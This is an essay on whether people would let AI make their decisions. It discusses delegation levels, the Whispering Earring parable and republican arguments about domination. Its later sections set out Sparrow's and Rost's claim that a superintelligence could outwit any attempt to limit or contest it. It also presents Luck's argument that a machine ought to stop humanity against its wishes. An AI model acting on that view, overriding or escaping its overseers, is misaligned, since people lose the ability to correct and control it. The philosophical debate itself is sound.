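# Would people let an AI make their decisions for them, and what would that show?

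## What it means to hand a decision over

Delegation is letting another person or a system make a choice that one could have made oneself. People constantly delegate to accountants who file their taxes and doctors who choose their medication, and for much of history they also consulted gods. They now turn to artificial intelligence (AI) as well. Chatbots answer questions about careers, health and love affairs, and AI agents, which are programs that can operate a computer as well as converse, book flights and send emails for their users.

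In the summer of 2022 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technologists, researchers, business people and activists about human control of machines in 2035. The resulting report, *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023), listed among the questions ahead when people would be willing to outsource decisions altogether. By November 2026 leaders of AI companies were arguing in public over whether humanity should ever outsource them to a superintelligent machine. "Handing a decision over" covers several acts that have little in common, and a person can be keen on one and horrified by another.

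### Four arrangements

Take Ruth, who lives in Leeds, where she has a decent job and most of her friends. A firm in Aberdeen has offered her a better-paid one. Her mother, who is getting frail, lives an hour from Leeds. Ruth has until Friday to reply, and she has an AI system to hand. There are at least four ways she could use it:

1. Information. The system looks up rents in Aberdeen, works out her pay after tax and finds the travel time to her mother's house. It stops there.
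2. Recommendation. The system tells her to take the job, with reasons if she wants them. She still has to write to the firm herself.
3. Revocable decision. The system picks Aberdeen, and will accept the offer at noon on Friday unless she stops it.
4. Binding decision. Ruth has arranged things beforehand so that the system's choice stands whatever she thinks of it on Friday. Perhaps she has signed a contract to that effect.

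Engineers have a finer scale with ten levels, which Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 and Shneiderman (2020) reprints in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. As the levels rise, it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. Above that, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, then allows a limited time for a veto, and at the highest level it decides everything and ignores the human. Ruth's recommendation and her revocable decision both fit on this scale. The binding decision does not quite fit, because the levels describe only what the machine does. They don't distinguish a computer that ignores Ruth because she asked it to last month from one that ignores her because nobody ever gave her a say.

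Shneiderman objects that a single scale of automation makes designers think more automation must mean less human control. He has a point, since a system that books the removal van and sorts out the lease for whichever job Ruth picks does a lot of work but makes almost no decisions. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, likewise treat delegation as a mixture of execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. The 289 Americans they surveyed often wanted the AI to do much of the work while a human stayed involved or kept final authority.

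One way to test who has the last word is to ask what happens if Ruth does nothing by Friday. She stays in Leeds if the AI has given her only information or a recommendation, but moves to Aberdeen if it has made a decision she can revoke. Delegation therefore begins with the revocable decision. Wheeler and colleagues also distinguish handing over a whole task from taking advice, though their reason is that the system may then plan and carry out actions for the user.

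A revocable decision can become binding without anyone saying so. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research that people and AI systems do together, treats human approval as real only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. If Ruth gets ten minutes to object while she is asleep, the decision binds her, whatever the arrangement is called in the settings menu. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A consultant can comment on the agent's work, pause it and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over. An observer can do little except switch the agent off. Feng and colleagues also argue that the developer chooses the level, since even a very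 capable agent can be required to ask before each step.

An off switch would not help Ruth much on Friday afternoon, because the firm would already have her acceptance and switching the system off would not withdraw it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists reversibility among the features that should govern how freely anyone delegates. In an example close to Ruth's case, it contrasts drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending one.

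### Advice and deference

Suppose the system only recommends Aberdeen. Ruth might consider the recommendation along with her mother, the money and her dislike of long winters, and then decide. In that case she has taken advice. Or she might set those reasons aside and go because the system told her to. This is deference, which means acting on another's judgement because it is theirs, without weighing the reasons oneself. If she goes, the firm in Aberdeen can't tell whether she took advice or deferred.

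Lange (2025) draws the same contrast for beliefs in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. On one view, which he calls AI preemptionism, the output of a reliable system should replace the user's own reasons. The case for this view rests on track records. Suppose the system gets nine yes-or-no questions in ten right, Ruth gets six in ten right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 42 questions in a hundred, and the system will be right on 36 of those. If Ruth goes with her own answer whenever they disagree, she will be wrong in six out of seven of those cases.

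Lange still rejects full replacement. The system may lack something Ruth knows, and because she cannot see how it reached its answer, she may assume it took that into account. He thinks users should defer by default to a system with an established advantage, except in four situations: the question lies outside the area where the system has a proven record, the system shows bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has a reason the system plausibly missed. On those terms, Ruth's decision seems poorly suited to default deference. Whether she should move depends partly on what she cares about, so it is hard to say what a scored record of correct answers would look like.

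Delegation and deference can also occur separately. If Ruth is exhausted and lets her partner choose, she has delegated the decision without thinking her partner's judgement is better than hers. If she follows every recommendation without a thought, she is deferring, but she hasn't formally delegated anything.

### What she hands over, and whose it is

If Ruth tells the system that she wants to see her mother twice a month and save for a house, and asks which job serves that better, she is handing over the choice of means. If she asks whether her mother ought to matter more to her than her career, and treats the answer as settled, she is handing over the choice of ends. It is then hard to say how anyone could check that the system chose well, because she has also handed over the standard for judging its choice. In practice the two overlap. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks by how far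 success is a matter of preference, and requests by how coarse they are. A request as coarse as "Find me a good job" requires the system to fill in some of Ruth's ends, whether or not she meant it to.

How much of her life the arrangement covers also matters. If the system decides only the Aberdeen question, she can look back in a year and choose whether to use it again. She loses that choice if the system decides everything, because whether to keep using it is then one of its decisions.

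The decision also affects other people. Ruth's partner has to move or live apart from her, and her mother loses a regular visitor. Ruth can agree to let a machine choose for her, but she can't agree on their behalf. The problem is greater when a manager relocating forty staff, or a government, hands over the decision.

A person can hand over the choice of means or of ends, one decision or all of them, and decisions about her own affairs or other people's. Combined with the four arrangements, these distinctions give thirty-two kinds of handing over, and a finding about one may not apply to another. If someone lets an app pick her route to the office, we still know little about whether she would let it pick the city she works in.

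### Oracles

An oracle is an adviser, real or imagined, that answers questions about what to do but does not act. The word comes from divination. At Dodona, a sanctuary of Zeus and Dione in north-western Greece, visitors scratched their questions on lead tablets. Travel is the largest category in *A Catalogue and Summary of Published Questions by Individuals* (Eidinow, 2007). One visitor asked whether it would be better to work with Diotimos in Megara, and another asked whether he would do better by moving to Alyzea. Around 400 BCE a man asked whether living in Kroton would be better for him, his children and his wife. What is probably the reply, "In Kroton," is on the back of the tablet.

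Eidinow thinks most of these people already knew where they wanted to go. Some seem to have given the god a few options to choose from. *Dodona and the Oracles*, an older account, describes a group that asked whether they would prosper most by going to one place, going to another or making a certain sale. It suggests that they had discussed the options beforehand and did not want to risk an answer that would please nobody. The tablet is badly broken, and Eidinow is more cautious about what it shows.

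If the older reading is right, those visitors decided which options to consider. AI assistants often supply the options, though the person still picks from them, as Danaher points out in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*. Whoever controls the options has a form of power even without the right of final approval, a point *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* makes about hypotheses and evidence in research. If the assistant's options never include asking the Aberdeen firm about working remotely, Ruth may never consider it.

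The Azande of central Africa gave an oracle much wider authority. An operator fed a strychnine-type poison called benge to a fowl, and the bird's death or survival was the answer. People considered this oracle the highest authority in Zande matters, according to *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, the Pitt Rivers Museum's catalogue entry for a photograph that the anthropologist Edward Evan Evans-Pritchard took between 1927 and 1930. The bird's death could not force anyone to act, so whatever power the oracle had came from the people who obeyed it.

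Writers on AI safety borrowed the word "oracle" for a system that only answers questions. Such a system is attractive partly because a machine with no access to bank accounts or laboratories can do less damage directly. But suppose Ruth has one and habitually does what it recommends. She still writes every letter herself, and nobody has taken any power away from her, yet she would have moved to Leeds or Lisbon if it had recommended either. Anyone with a list of its answers could work out the course of her life without knowing what she wanted. In that sense an adviser that never acts can govern a life, as happens in "The Whispering Earring", Scott Alexander's story about a piece of jewellery whose advice is always right.

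Tomašev and colleagues use "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. Ruth is supposed to be the AI's boss, but she is the one following instructions in this way. She could still ignore tomorrow's answer, which a binding contract would not allow. Philosophers disagree about how much that unused power is worth.

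### Three inferences from a wish to delegate

Suppose Ruth wants the system to decide. People tend to draw one of three conclusions from a wish like hers, and each requires another assumption.

Ruth's wish to let the system decide is good evidence that doing so would be good for her only if the wish is a reliable sign of what will make her life go well. It may be, but it may also come from tiredness, or from wanting someone else to blame if Aberdeen turns out badly. Someone who has gone years without making a decision may also want to carry on that way because she has adjusted to it, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. Danaher holds that no third party can second-guess people's judgement of whether an option they have already taken makes them happy, but he allows that they may be bad at predicting whether a future option will. Ruth's wish is a prediction of this kind. It is also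 partly a prediction about the system, and the company behind that system may have commercial aims that differ from hers.

Another conclusion is that letting the system decide respects Ruth's autonomy. Autonomy here means governing one's life by one's own values and judgement. (Engineers, including Feng and colleagues, use the same word for how far a machine runs without its user, which is nearly the opposite concern.) The conclusion is right in one sense, since forbidding Ruth to delegate would override her choice. It is harder to show that she is still autonomous afterwards, which requires the premise that a free choice to delegate gives the system's later choices the same standing.

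Danaher tests AI assistants against three conditions that he takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz: the chooser must have a rationale she can understand, an adequate range of valuable options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. He concedes that if Ruth always carries out a single recommendation that she does not understand, she may fail the first condition. But he replies that she still controls the decision to defer and understands her reasons for deferring. That reply seems reasonable for Aberdeen but less clearly so for the ten-thousandth decision, and Danaher himself sees a serious problem once deference becomes completely automatic.

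The last conclusion is that the arrangement cannot be servitude, because Ruth wanted it. This assumes that nobody can be a servant willingly, or at least contentedly. Republican political theorists reject that assumption, since they define domination as exposure to another's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not anyone uses it. Danaher also denies that people are slaves to AI assistants, but his reason is that no law or moral duty compels them to use one and they keep some control over how much they do. His argument depends on people being able to stop, whatever they wanted at the start, so it covers information, recommendations and decisions Ruth can really revoke. It doesn't support the binding arrangement, however happily she signed. That arrangement might make her better off and still leave her a servant, so evidence for one of these conclusions is not automatically evidence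 for the others.

### What each kind of evidence can test

Philosophers can use arguments and thought experiments to work out whether a conclusion follows and what someone must accept to keep it. They can also stipulate a perfect adviser, which no laboratory has, but they can't use these methods to find out how many people would want one.

Experiments with money at stake get closer to that. A researcher can hold the outcomes equal and measure how much people will pay to choose for themselves, or to avoid choosing. This separates a taste for deciding from a hope of better results. The sums are usually small, though, and nobody has to make a major change such as moving to another city.

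Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about handing a decision over, but the answers concern situations the respondents are not in, so the details of the scenario and the sample matter a good deal. Wheeler and colleagues gave each respondent nine written scenarios from a set of 45. All the respondents had used AI before, so their answers are weak evidence about people who never have. In Anderson and Rainie's canvass, 56% of the experts expected that by 2035 designers would not make systems that let people easily control most technology-aided decisions. That is a forecast about design from a non-random sample, and it does not measure anyone's wish to delegate.

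Usage logs show what people ask for without a researcher prompting them. A log might well contain Ruth's question about Aberdeen and the answer she got, but it would not usually show whether she went or what she would have done without the answer, let alone whether she was glad of it a year later.

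## Thought experiments about an adviser that is always right

An AI system might be wrong, which gives Ruth an easy reason not to let it send her to Aberdeen. Philosophers and fiction writers can remove that reason by stipulating an adviser that never makes mistakes. Anyone who still refuses must object to something besides bad advice, or doesn't quite believe the stipulation.

### The Whispering Earring

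Scott Alexander's 2012 blog post *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* describes a fictional topaz earring that whispers to anyone who puts it on, "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this advice, the earring never repeats it.

From then on the earring advises her whenever she has a decision to make. Its advice may not be the best possible, but it is always better than what she would have come up with on her own, and its only goal is her happiness. If she would be happiest doing sloppy work and going back to bed, the earring tells her to do that. At first it advises her only on large matters, such as whether to become a soldier. Later it also tells her when to go to bed and what to eat for breakfast. Eventually it switches to its native language of hisses and clicks, each of which stands for the movement of a muscle. With practice, her body responds as automatically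 as it would flinch at a loud noise. She usually ends up rich and popular, with a big, happy family. In a chronicle of 274 wearers, nobody regretted taking the earring's advice, and anyone who ignored it came to regret that.

A visitor named Kadmi Rachumion then investigates and confirms that the earring's first advice is always to remove it. The priests who prepare bodies for burial admit to him that the wearers' brains had withered in the neocortex, the part associated with deliberate thought, and swollen in the regions that handle reflexes. Kadmi puts the earring on, questions it for two hours, takes it off and tells his hosts to lock it away.

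The earring is an oracle throughout. But a recommendation leaves the choice with Ruth only if she has a moment between hearing it and acting on it, and by the last stage the earring's wearer has no such moment.

### What the story warns against

Most readers take the story as a warning against handing one's agency to a machine, however kind it seems. In a post on the forum LessWrong, a writer called Dentosal applied it to the temptation to let Anthropic's AI system Claude, or a later assistant, take over planning and getting things done. *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of The Whispering Earring* (2026) is a reply to that post and to a comment on it by a user called uugr, who argued that the earring may know exactly what would make someone happy and still not be that person.

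Alexander, however, wrote in a follow-up a few days after the story that it concerned "the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself". A reader quoted this in a Hacker News discussion, reproduced by the site frontpage, and another pointed out that Alexander had also admitted the parable didn't work. The second reader doubted that any story with a talking earring could carry the intended moral, because a woman who made perfect decisions with her own brain would be working it hard, so it wouldn't waste away.

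The objection is a good one, though the last lines of the story fit Alexander's account. In them, a commentator remarks that it is lucky people are foolish, since otherwise the little freedom they have would be wasted. Someone who always knew the best option would have nothing left to decide, whether the knowledge came from an earring or from her own head. On this view, the harm comes from perfect knowledge, so the idea bears more on omniscience than on delegation.

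The earring's opening advice, to take it off, causes a different problem. The earring is always right about what will make people happiest, so when it tells Ruth to take it off, she would be happier without it, even taking the riches and family into account. If she refuses to wear it, she is following good advice and needn't value freedom above happiness. One participant in the frontpage thread inferred that every wearer should regret having kept it on. To find out whether they would trade happiness for agency, readers have to imagine an earring that doesn't give the warning.

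### Whether the earring becomes the wearer

The essay *Contra The Usual Interpretation* defends the earring by arguing that its wearers survive. They have lost their neocortexes, yet they still seem to love their families and pursue their own aims. The essay reasons that the information needed for this must be in the earring, the only place left. It treats the earring as the same kind of device as the jewel in Greg Egan's story "Learning to Be Me", which learns to mirror its carrier's brain until surgeons can discard the brain. It also cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that psychological continuity is what matters in survival and, if Parfit is right, a wearer has moved into the earring rather than died.

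Its author also denies that the adviser would go too far by controlling the muscles. Nobody consciously works out how far to contract each muscle when pronouncing a word, so people already leave most of their movements to systems they don't consciously control. The author takes stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and fully identifies with the more effective person who results. The warning might be a kind of consent notice for people whose theory of identity implies that the process is death.

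The comparison with Egan's jewel is imperfect because the jewel learns to do what the person would have done, whereas the earring always gives better advice than its wearer could come up with. Critics of the essay replied that something that achieves your goals better than you do is not therefore you. That seems right, since a fund manager may want exactly what Ruth wants for her savings, and get her more of it than she could, without becoming Ruth.

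The essay answers that the earring preserves an improved Ruth, as the stimulants preserve an improved author. But someone who has taken a stimulant still chooses what to do next. And the earring keeps Ruth in character only while that makes her happiest. If she is prickly but would be happier laughing off her sister's insults, the earring has her laugh. After forty years of such corrections she may be delightful company, but it is far from obvious that she is still Ruth. Alexander made a similar point to a reader who didn't care who was living the successful life, so long as someone was. He asked whether the reader would swallow a worm that ate her brain, absorbed her goals and then lived roughly her life, only better.

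Nobody in the story could check which account is true. A commenter under *Contra The Usual Interpretation* argued that proving a copy of a mind to be close enough to the original would in general take an impossible amount of computation. Another reader replied that this argument required more precision than a mind needs. The wearer's problem is simpler, because she has lost the faculty she would use to check. Her friends can only watch what she does, and the earring selects all of it, including anything she might say about regret. The chronicle's record of wearers without regrets is therefore unreliable as evidence. *Contra The Usual Interpretation* acknowledges that wearers may have been unable to express regret.

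If the essay were right about identity, the story would no longer help us judge whether handing over one's decisions is a good idea. Delegation requires someone else to delegate to, and an earring that had become Ruth would not be advising her or deciding for her.

### Lem's adviser and Nozick's machine

In Stanisław Lem's *Automatthew's Friend* (1964), one of his fables about robots, a perfectly rational adviser sits in its owner's ear. The device is selfless, indestructible and devoted to him. When he ends up in a hopeless situation, it recommends a quick and efficient suicide. A reader in the frontpage thread says it does so purely out of care for his state of mind.

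This is sound advice if all that counts is how much misery the owner has ahead of him. Alexander's earring looks more attractive mainly because its advice leads to lives most readers would want. If someone in Automatthew's position wore the earring, it might well whisper "Better for you if you drown", following the same rule. An adviser can be always right only by some standard, so Ruth would be letting it decide her goals as well as how to reach them.

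In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains and feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse, and concluded that something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside. He thought they want to actually do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people did not make.

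The earring passes the last of these tests, since the wearer's family and fortune are real. It is closer to Nozick's "result machine", which brings about in the world whatever result a person would have brought about. He found such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". The earring also lives the wearer's life for them, though it gets better results than they would have and uses their own hands. So someone who rejects the experience machine only because its pleasures are fake has no reason to reject the earring, and an objection to it has to come from the wish to do things oneself.

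### Already wearing it

People might also refuse to plug in because they are reluctant to leave the life they have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing Nozick's question. He asked undergraduates to imagine that a stranger at the door tells them they have been in an experience machine all along, by mistake. They can stay, with no memory of the conversation, or go back to their real lives. When they were told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When they were told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay, and when they were told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did.

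If people cared about reality above everything else, most of them should have left in every version. Caring only about pleasant experience would not easily explain why about half would give up a machine designed to provide it when they knew nothing about the alternative. De Brigard's explanation is that people are biased towards the life they know. The Monaco result fits that explanation well, because half of the students turned down both reality and a fortune. However, the groups were small, so the 4-point gap between the Monaco version and the one without details is not good evidence of a difference. The students were also answering a question about a science-fiction visitor, and some may have pictured prison or Monaco more vividly than the machine.

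Now imagine that the stranger tells Ruth she has worn an invisible earring since childhood, that it chose Leeds, her job and her partner, and that he can take it out. Suppose first that her brain is intact. I can only guess what she would do, but De Brigard's results suggest that many people in her place would keep the earring, including people who would never have put it on. The value they place on deciding for themselves couldn't explain both refusing to put it on and refusing to have it taken out, so at least one refusal would come from attachment to the way things are.

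If a lifelong wearer's neocortex has wasted away, she has a strong reason to keep the earring in, because removing it would leave a body with excellent reflexes and nobody to direct them. A patient on a ventilator has the same reason to stay on it. This doesn't show that she should have put the earring on in the first place. Nor would it help to hear her say that she is content and doesn't want to take it out, because the earring would be choosing the muscle movements that produce her words.

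### Changing one feature at a time

There is little evidence about what puts people off the earring. Most of it is comments from readers of Alexander's blog or Hacker News, who don't represent people in general. But several of them redesigned the device until they found it acceptable, and their changes suggest what they had objected to.

Inaccuracy is the easiest explanation to rule out for why readers recoil from Alexander's earring, because the earring is never wrong. If it were wrong one time in ten, Ruth would have an extra reason to refuse it.

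The withering of the wearer's brain matters much more. An early reader of Alexander's story complained that it made the earring too easy to turn down, and proposed a pair of glasses instead. The glasses make a trustworthy business partner look well dressed, give the person pitching a bad career move an annoying voice, and make salad taste amazing. The wearer sets a dial from 0 to 1, and at 0.1 the glasses only protect her from the tricks she is most likely to fall for. The reader expected the glasses to change the brain a little too, but found it far harder to say what the wearer would lose. Someone else asked whether the wearer's own judgement would keep developing, and would have considered an earring that helped her learn faster.

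Some people would object to the earring even if it did not atrophy their brains. A participant in the frontpage thread imagined doing a crossword while a voice whispers each letter. The voice harms nobody's brain, but it ruins the crossword, because people want to solve it themselves. Another participant replied that an earring that was really always right would keep quiet then. I think this reply works only if the earring counts solving the puzzle as part of what is good for the wearer. If it does, it would rarely speak to a woman who wanted to make all her own decisions, as others want to solve their own crosswords. Alexander's earring speaks more often over time, so either its wearers care little about deciding for themselves or it gives little weight to their wish to decide.

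Alexander doesn't say who made the earring. Suppose an advertising company made it, but every whisper stayed the same. The wearer's life would go exactly as before, so any new objection can't be about how her life goes. It may come from disbelief that the whispers would stay the same, since no buyer could be sure the next update wouldn't change them. Or it may be the republican complaint about domination, because the company would have power over her.

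The earring's appeal also depends on whether the wearer is free to take it off. One reader of Alexander's story would wear it for a day or two each week and obey it, but would take it off for a month if it ever recommended something without a plausible rationale. That rule would let Ruth compare life with and without the earring. A comment under the Substack copy of *Contra The Usual Interpretation* suggests that other people might instead demand she wear one, to protect themselves from her bad decisions.

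Alexander's earring is easy to remove, and Kadmi removes it, but long-term wearers lose the ability to decide to. Atrophy and being unable to remove the earring are therefore much the same problem. I think this loss explains most of the refusal, and the crossword example explains the rest. People will take a lot of excellent advice if they can still judge it and stop taking it. The versions that readers devised or were willing to consider, which were the dial, the part-time rule and the learning aid, all protect that ability.

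### How far to trust these reactions

A thought experiment can test whether someone's reason for refusing an adviser is their only one. If Ruth would refuse an earring that always gave her correct advice, did no harm and was easy to remove, fear of error isn't her only reason, even if she thought it was. But there are specific reasons to be careful in interpreting reactions to the earring.

People learned their instincts about advisers from fallible ones, many of whom had something to sell, and readers keep those instincts even when told that the earring is never wrong. The story's sinister details also affect how they react. Alexander includes corpses, a treasure vault and a sinister native language for the earring, and an early commenter mocked the shrunken brain as a signal "as subtle as no longer enjoying classical music". Some of the same readers might have wanted the device if he had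 made it a cheerful wristwatch.

The idea of a perfect adviser may be incoherent. A participant in the frontpage thread asked whether he was the man who loves cake or the man who wants to be in shape, and predicted that the earring would soon go insane. Ruth wants the money in Aberdeen, and she also wants to be near her mother. Until somebody decides how much each counts, there may be no fact about which job is better for her. If the earring recommends one anyway, it has decided for her how much each counts, which is the decision she most needed to make.

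## The argument that obeying a kind machine is servitude

The Whispering Earring is kind to its wearers, and nobody makes them put it on, but some philosophers would still say the wearers live in servitude. Writers made this charge against contented people centuries before computers existed, though they disagreed about which kinds of obedience count as servitude.

### Willing subjects before computers

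Étienne de La Boétie wrote *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* around 1548, when he was about eighteen. In it, he asked why a million people obey one man who has only two eyes and two hands. He answered that a tyrant has only the power his subjects lend him. They serve as his soldiers and spies, and they would be free as soon as they stopped obeying. Mostly they don't stop, because they grew up in servitude and take it for granted.

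La Boétie distrusted even kind masters. Nobody can be sure that a master will be kind, he wrote, "since it is always in his power to be cruel whenever he pleases". He thought it unwise to give special powers even to a leader who had protected his people with rare foresight, because this moves him from a position where he was doing good to one where he can do harm. The people of Syracuse gave Dionysius command of their army during a war, and he came home and made himself their tyrant.

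La Boétie did not object to gratitude for help. He would probably have been content for Ruth to ask an AI system about Aberdeen, and started to worry when, after ten good recommendations, she gave it her bank password and the authority to sign contracts. His remedy for tyranny is to stop obeying. This works perfectly if the system only answers questions, since Ruth can ignore it. It would work much less well against a machine that ran the power stations and factories without human staff, because that machine, unlike a tyrant, would not depend on its subjects to carry out its orders.

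Immanuel Kant's 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* complains that most people gladly remain minors for life. By minority Kant meant the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from someone else. People bring it on themselves when they lack the courage or resolution to use the understanding they have. They rely on a book for understanding, a spiritual adviser for conscience and a doctor for their regimen. Kant sums up their attitude as "I need not think, if only I can pay", which could also describe someone who subscribes to a chatbot to avoid thinking. He says their guardians keep them as docile as domesticated animals and warn them that walking alone is dangerous, but he thought they would learn to walk after a few falls.

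Kant objects to handing over one's thinking, however good the advice received in return. He would not object if Ruth read the system's recommendation and weighed it herself, or if she relied on it for something she really lacked the understanding to judge, such as the right dose of a heart drug. But she is able to decide about Aberdeen, and if she lets the system decide because deciding is unpleasant, she fits his description exactly. He did allow people to postpone enlightenment for a while on their own account, though never to renounce it, so he might have forgiven her for doing this once, on a Friday when she was tired. He also wrote mainly about religion, where he considered minority most harmful and most disgraceful, so his argument applies more closely to a question about how much her mother ought to matter than to one about rents.

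In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended the rule that a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery is void. He argued that society leaves people alone in their own affairs partly because a voluntary choice is evidence that what they choose is desirable to them, or at least endurable. A man who sells himself makes one such choice and gives up all the later ones. His staying is then no evidence that he finds slavery desirable or endurable, because he can't leave. Enforcing the contract would therefore defeat the purpose of leaving him free to choose.

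Mill's reasoning counts against binding oneself to an AI for life. It probably doesn't count against a contract that covers only the Aberdeen job, since Mill thought people should generally keep their commitments. His reasoning most favors a revocable arrangement, because each time Ruth could stop the system and chooses not to, she adds a little to the evidence that it suits her. Mill also held that people must be free to advise whatever others are free to do. He hesitated only over advisers who make a living by encouraging a vice, such as the keepers of gambling houses. An assistant is somewhat like these advisers if its maker earns more when Ruth depends on it more.

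### Sparrow on friendly AI

La Boétie objected to kind masters largely because they might not stay kind. A recent version of his argument applies even to a master who would stay kind.

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that once computers got control, people would survive only if the computers let them. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about this have concluded that we need to make such machines friendly, so that they keep caring about human interests. The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) argues that this would not solve the problem, because people would still be in the position of pets, even if their owners were kind.

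Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit, the best-known contemporary defender of the republican view that another's power to interfere makes people unfree even if it goes unused. Pettit's definition of domination has three conditions. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere with the other, that it can do so on an arbitrary basis, and that the interference affects choices the other is in a position to make. With this definition, Sparrow's argument goes as follows:

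1. People should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free while another agent dominates them.
3. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices on an arbitrary basis.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in people's choices on an arbitrary basis.
5. So a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, and they should not want one to exist.

The fourth step is the controversial one, and it depends on the word "arbitrary". Pettit uses it to mean that the agent can interfere or not as it pleases, and that nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they see those interests. He does not mean that the agent is capricious, as the word suggests in ordinary English. Taxes interfere with people's choices, but they need not be arbitrary in a democracy, because citizens have some control over them. Similarly, a friend who locks up an alcoholic's drink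 does not dominate him if he asked her to and can get the key back.

Pettit thinks people can force whoever holds power to follow their interests if they can effectively contest its decisions. Sparrow describes this as making power "hostage to reason", and he stresses both nouns. A government has to give reasons that its citizens accept, and if they are not convinced, they must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A friendly superintelligence might be very good at giving reasons, and it could ask everyone what they wanted and then carry out their wishes. But writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could outwit any attempt to limit its power, and if they are right, nobody could stop it.

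Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why better institutions might not help. If a central bank has too much power, legislators can rewrite its mandate. But if a machine's power comes from the gap between its abilities and everyone else's, a new mandate would not close that gap. A legal right to override the machine would also do little for people who could not use it in practice. Rost thinks political theorists don't yet know what it would mean to contest such an agent's decisions.

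This argument does not depend on the machine being unkind. Pettit compares a person with a kind master to a horse whose rider lets it go where it likes but still holds the reins. He also argues that a master's good will cannot make anyone free. If it could, people could free themselves by flattering whoever had power over them, which is absurd. Pettit's objection goes further than La Boétie's worry about what a master might do tomorrow. Proof that the master would always be kind would remove that worry, but the subjects could still act only with his permission.

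Pettit also offers a quick check, the eyeball test: people who do not dominate each other can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow thinks humanity would fail this test with a superintelligence, because people would know that their survival depended on its permission and would try to please it, as dogs try to please whoever feeds them. The test directly measures how people feel, and Sparrow acknowledges that it reveals real domination only if people judge their relationships accurately. People who had loved and trusted their machine since childhood might look into its cameras without fear or deference, and so pass the test, even though the relationship met all three of Pettit's conditions for domination.

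Sparrow considers two ways engineers might hardwire the machine's friendliness. The first is to build an AI that wants to serve humanity and never wants to change its motives. Sparrow replies that it could still eat people if it wanted to, so they would still depend on its wishes. The second is to make it impossible for the AI ever to want to harm anyone. He accepts that people's freedom requires something like this, but doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. If someone did, he thinks, the machine might have a fixed idea of people's interests that differed from their own view of them. He also wonders whether a thing with such limits on its desires would be an agent at all, or "genuinely" intelligent. He admits that the whole case pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits.

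The doubt about whether the hardwired machine is an agent seems to help Sparrow's opponents, because only an agent can be a master. If the machine isn't an agent, it dominates people no more than a river does, and any servitude that remains must be to whoever designed it.

### Luck's reply

In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024, in print 2025), the philosopher Morgan Luck points out that Sparrow's argument also applies to God. Replacing "a friendly superintelligence" with "God" in the last two steps leads to the conclusion that people should not want God to exist. That would surprise believers, and also people who don't believe in God but wish they could.

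Luck borrows Richard Swinburne's definition of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, so his argument doesn't depend on the God of any particular scripture. Swinburne argues that such a God must also be perfectly good, since he would always know the best action and nothing irrational would keep him from doing it. Luck's argument requires that this God could intervene in the world, but not that he ever does.

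Luck then looks for a difference between God and the machine that would let someone accept Sparrow's argument and still want God to exist, but he finds none in Sparrow's own points. God is benevolent, but Sparrow has already said that benevolence doesn't help. God might consult people before acting, but they could not overthrow him if they disliked the result. They also can't look him in the eye as equals. God is unable to want anything evil, rather like the hardwired AI, but people don't usually conclude that he isn't an agent. Luck adds that most readers can't genuinely want to torture a child for fun, and they are agents.

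Another difference looks more promising, which is that people would have to build the AI, whereas they have no say in whether God exists. This matters to Sparrow's practical conclusion that people who take superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to research AI at all. It doesn't help with Luck's question, because people can be glad or sorry about things they can't change.

A second difference is that God is good by definition, while an AI would be friendly only if its engineers had succeeded, and they might be wrong in thinking they had. La Boétie could use this difference, since he objected to masters partly because nobody can be sure they will be kind. Sparrow can't, because he claims that the machine's power would enslave people even if its kindness were certain. He could argue instead that the machine might not really be friendly, but that is the familiar argument about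 unsafe AI, and the republican theory would add little to it.

Someone could also accept the conclusion and hope that there is no God. Luck's parallel isn't a problem for people who object to living under any all-powerful ruler, however good.

Luck himself avoids the conclusion by revising the first premise. He imagines a future in which people use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves, become decadent and decide to wipe out every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. They go ahead if the machine can never act against their interests, but it stops them if it can. Luck thinks the future in which it stops them is clearly better, even though the machine dominates humanity. He concludes that people should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate them for the right reasons, and he calls this being optimally free. His ideal ruler would leave people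 as much freedom as possible and weigh the loss of freedom before every intervention. It would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a bit too harshly.

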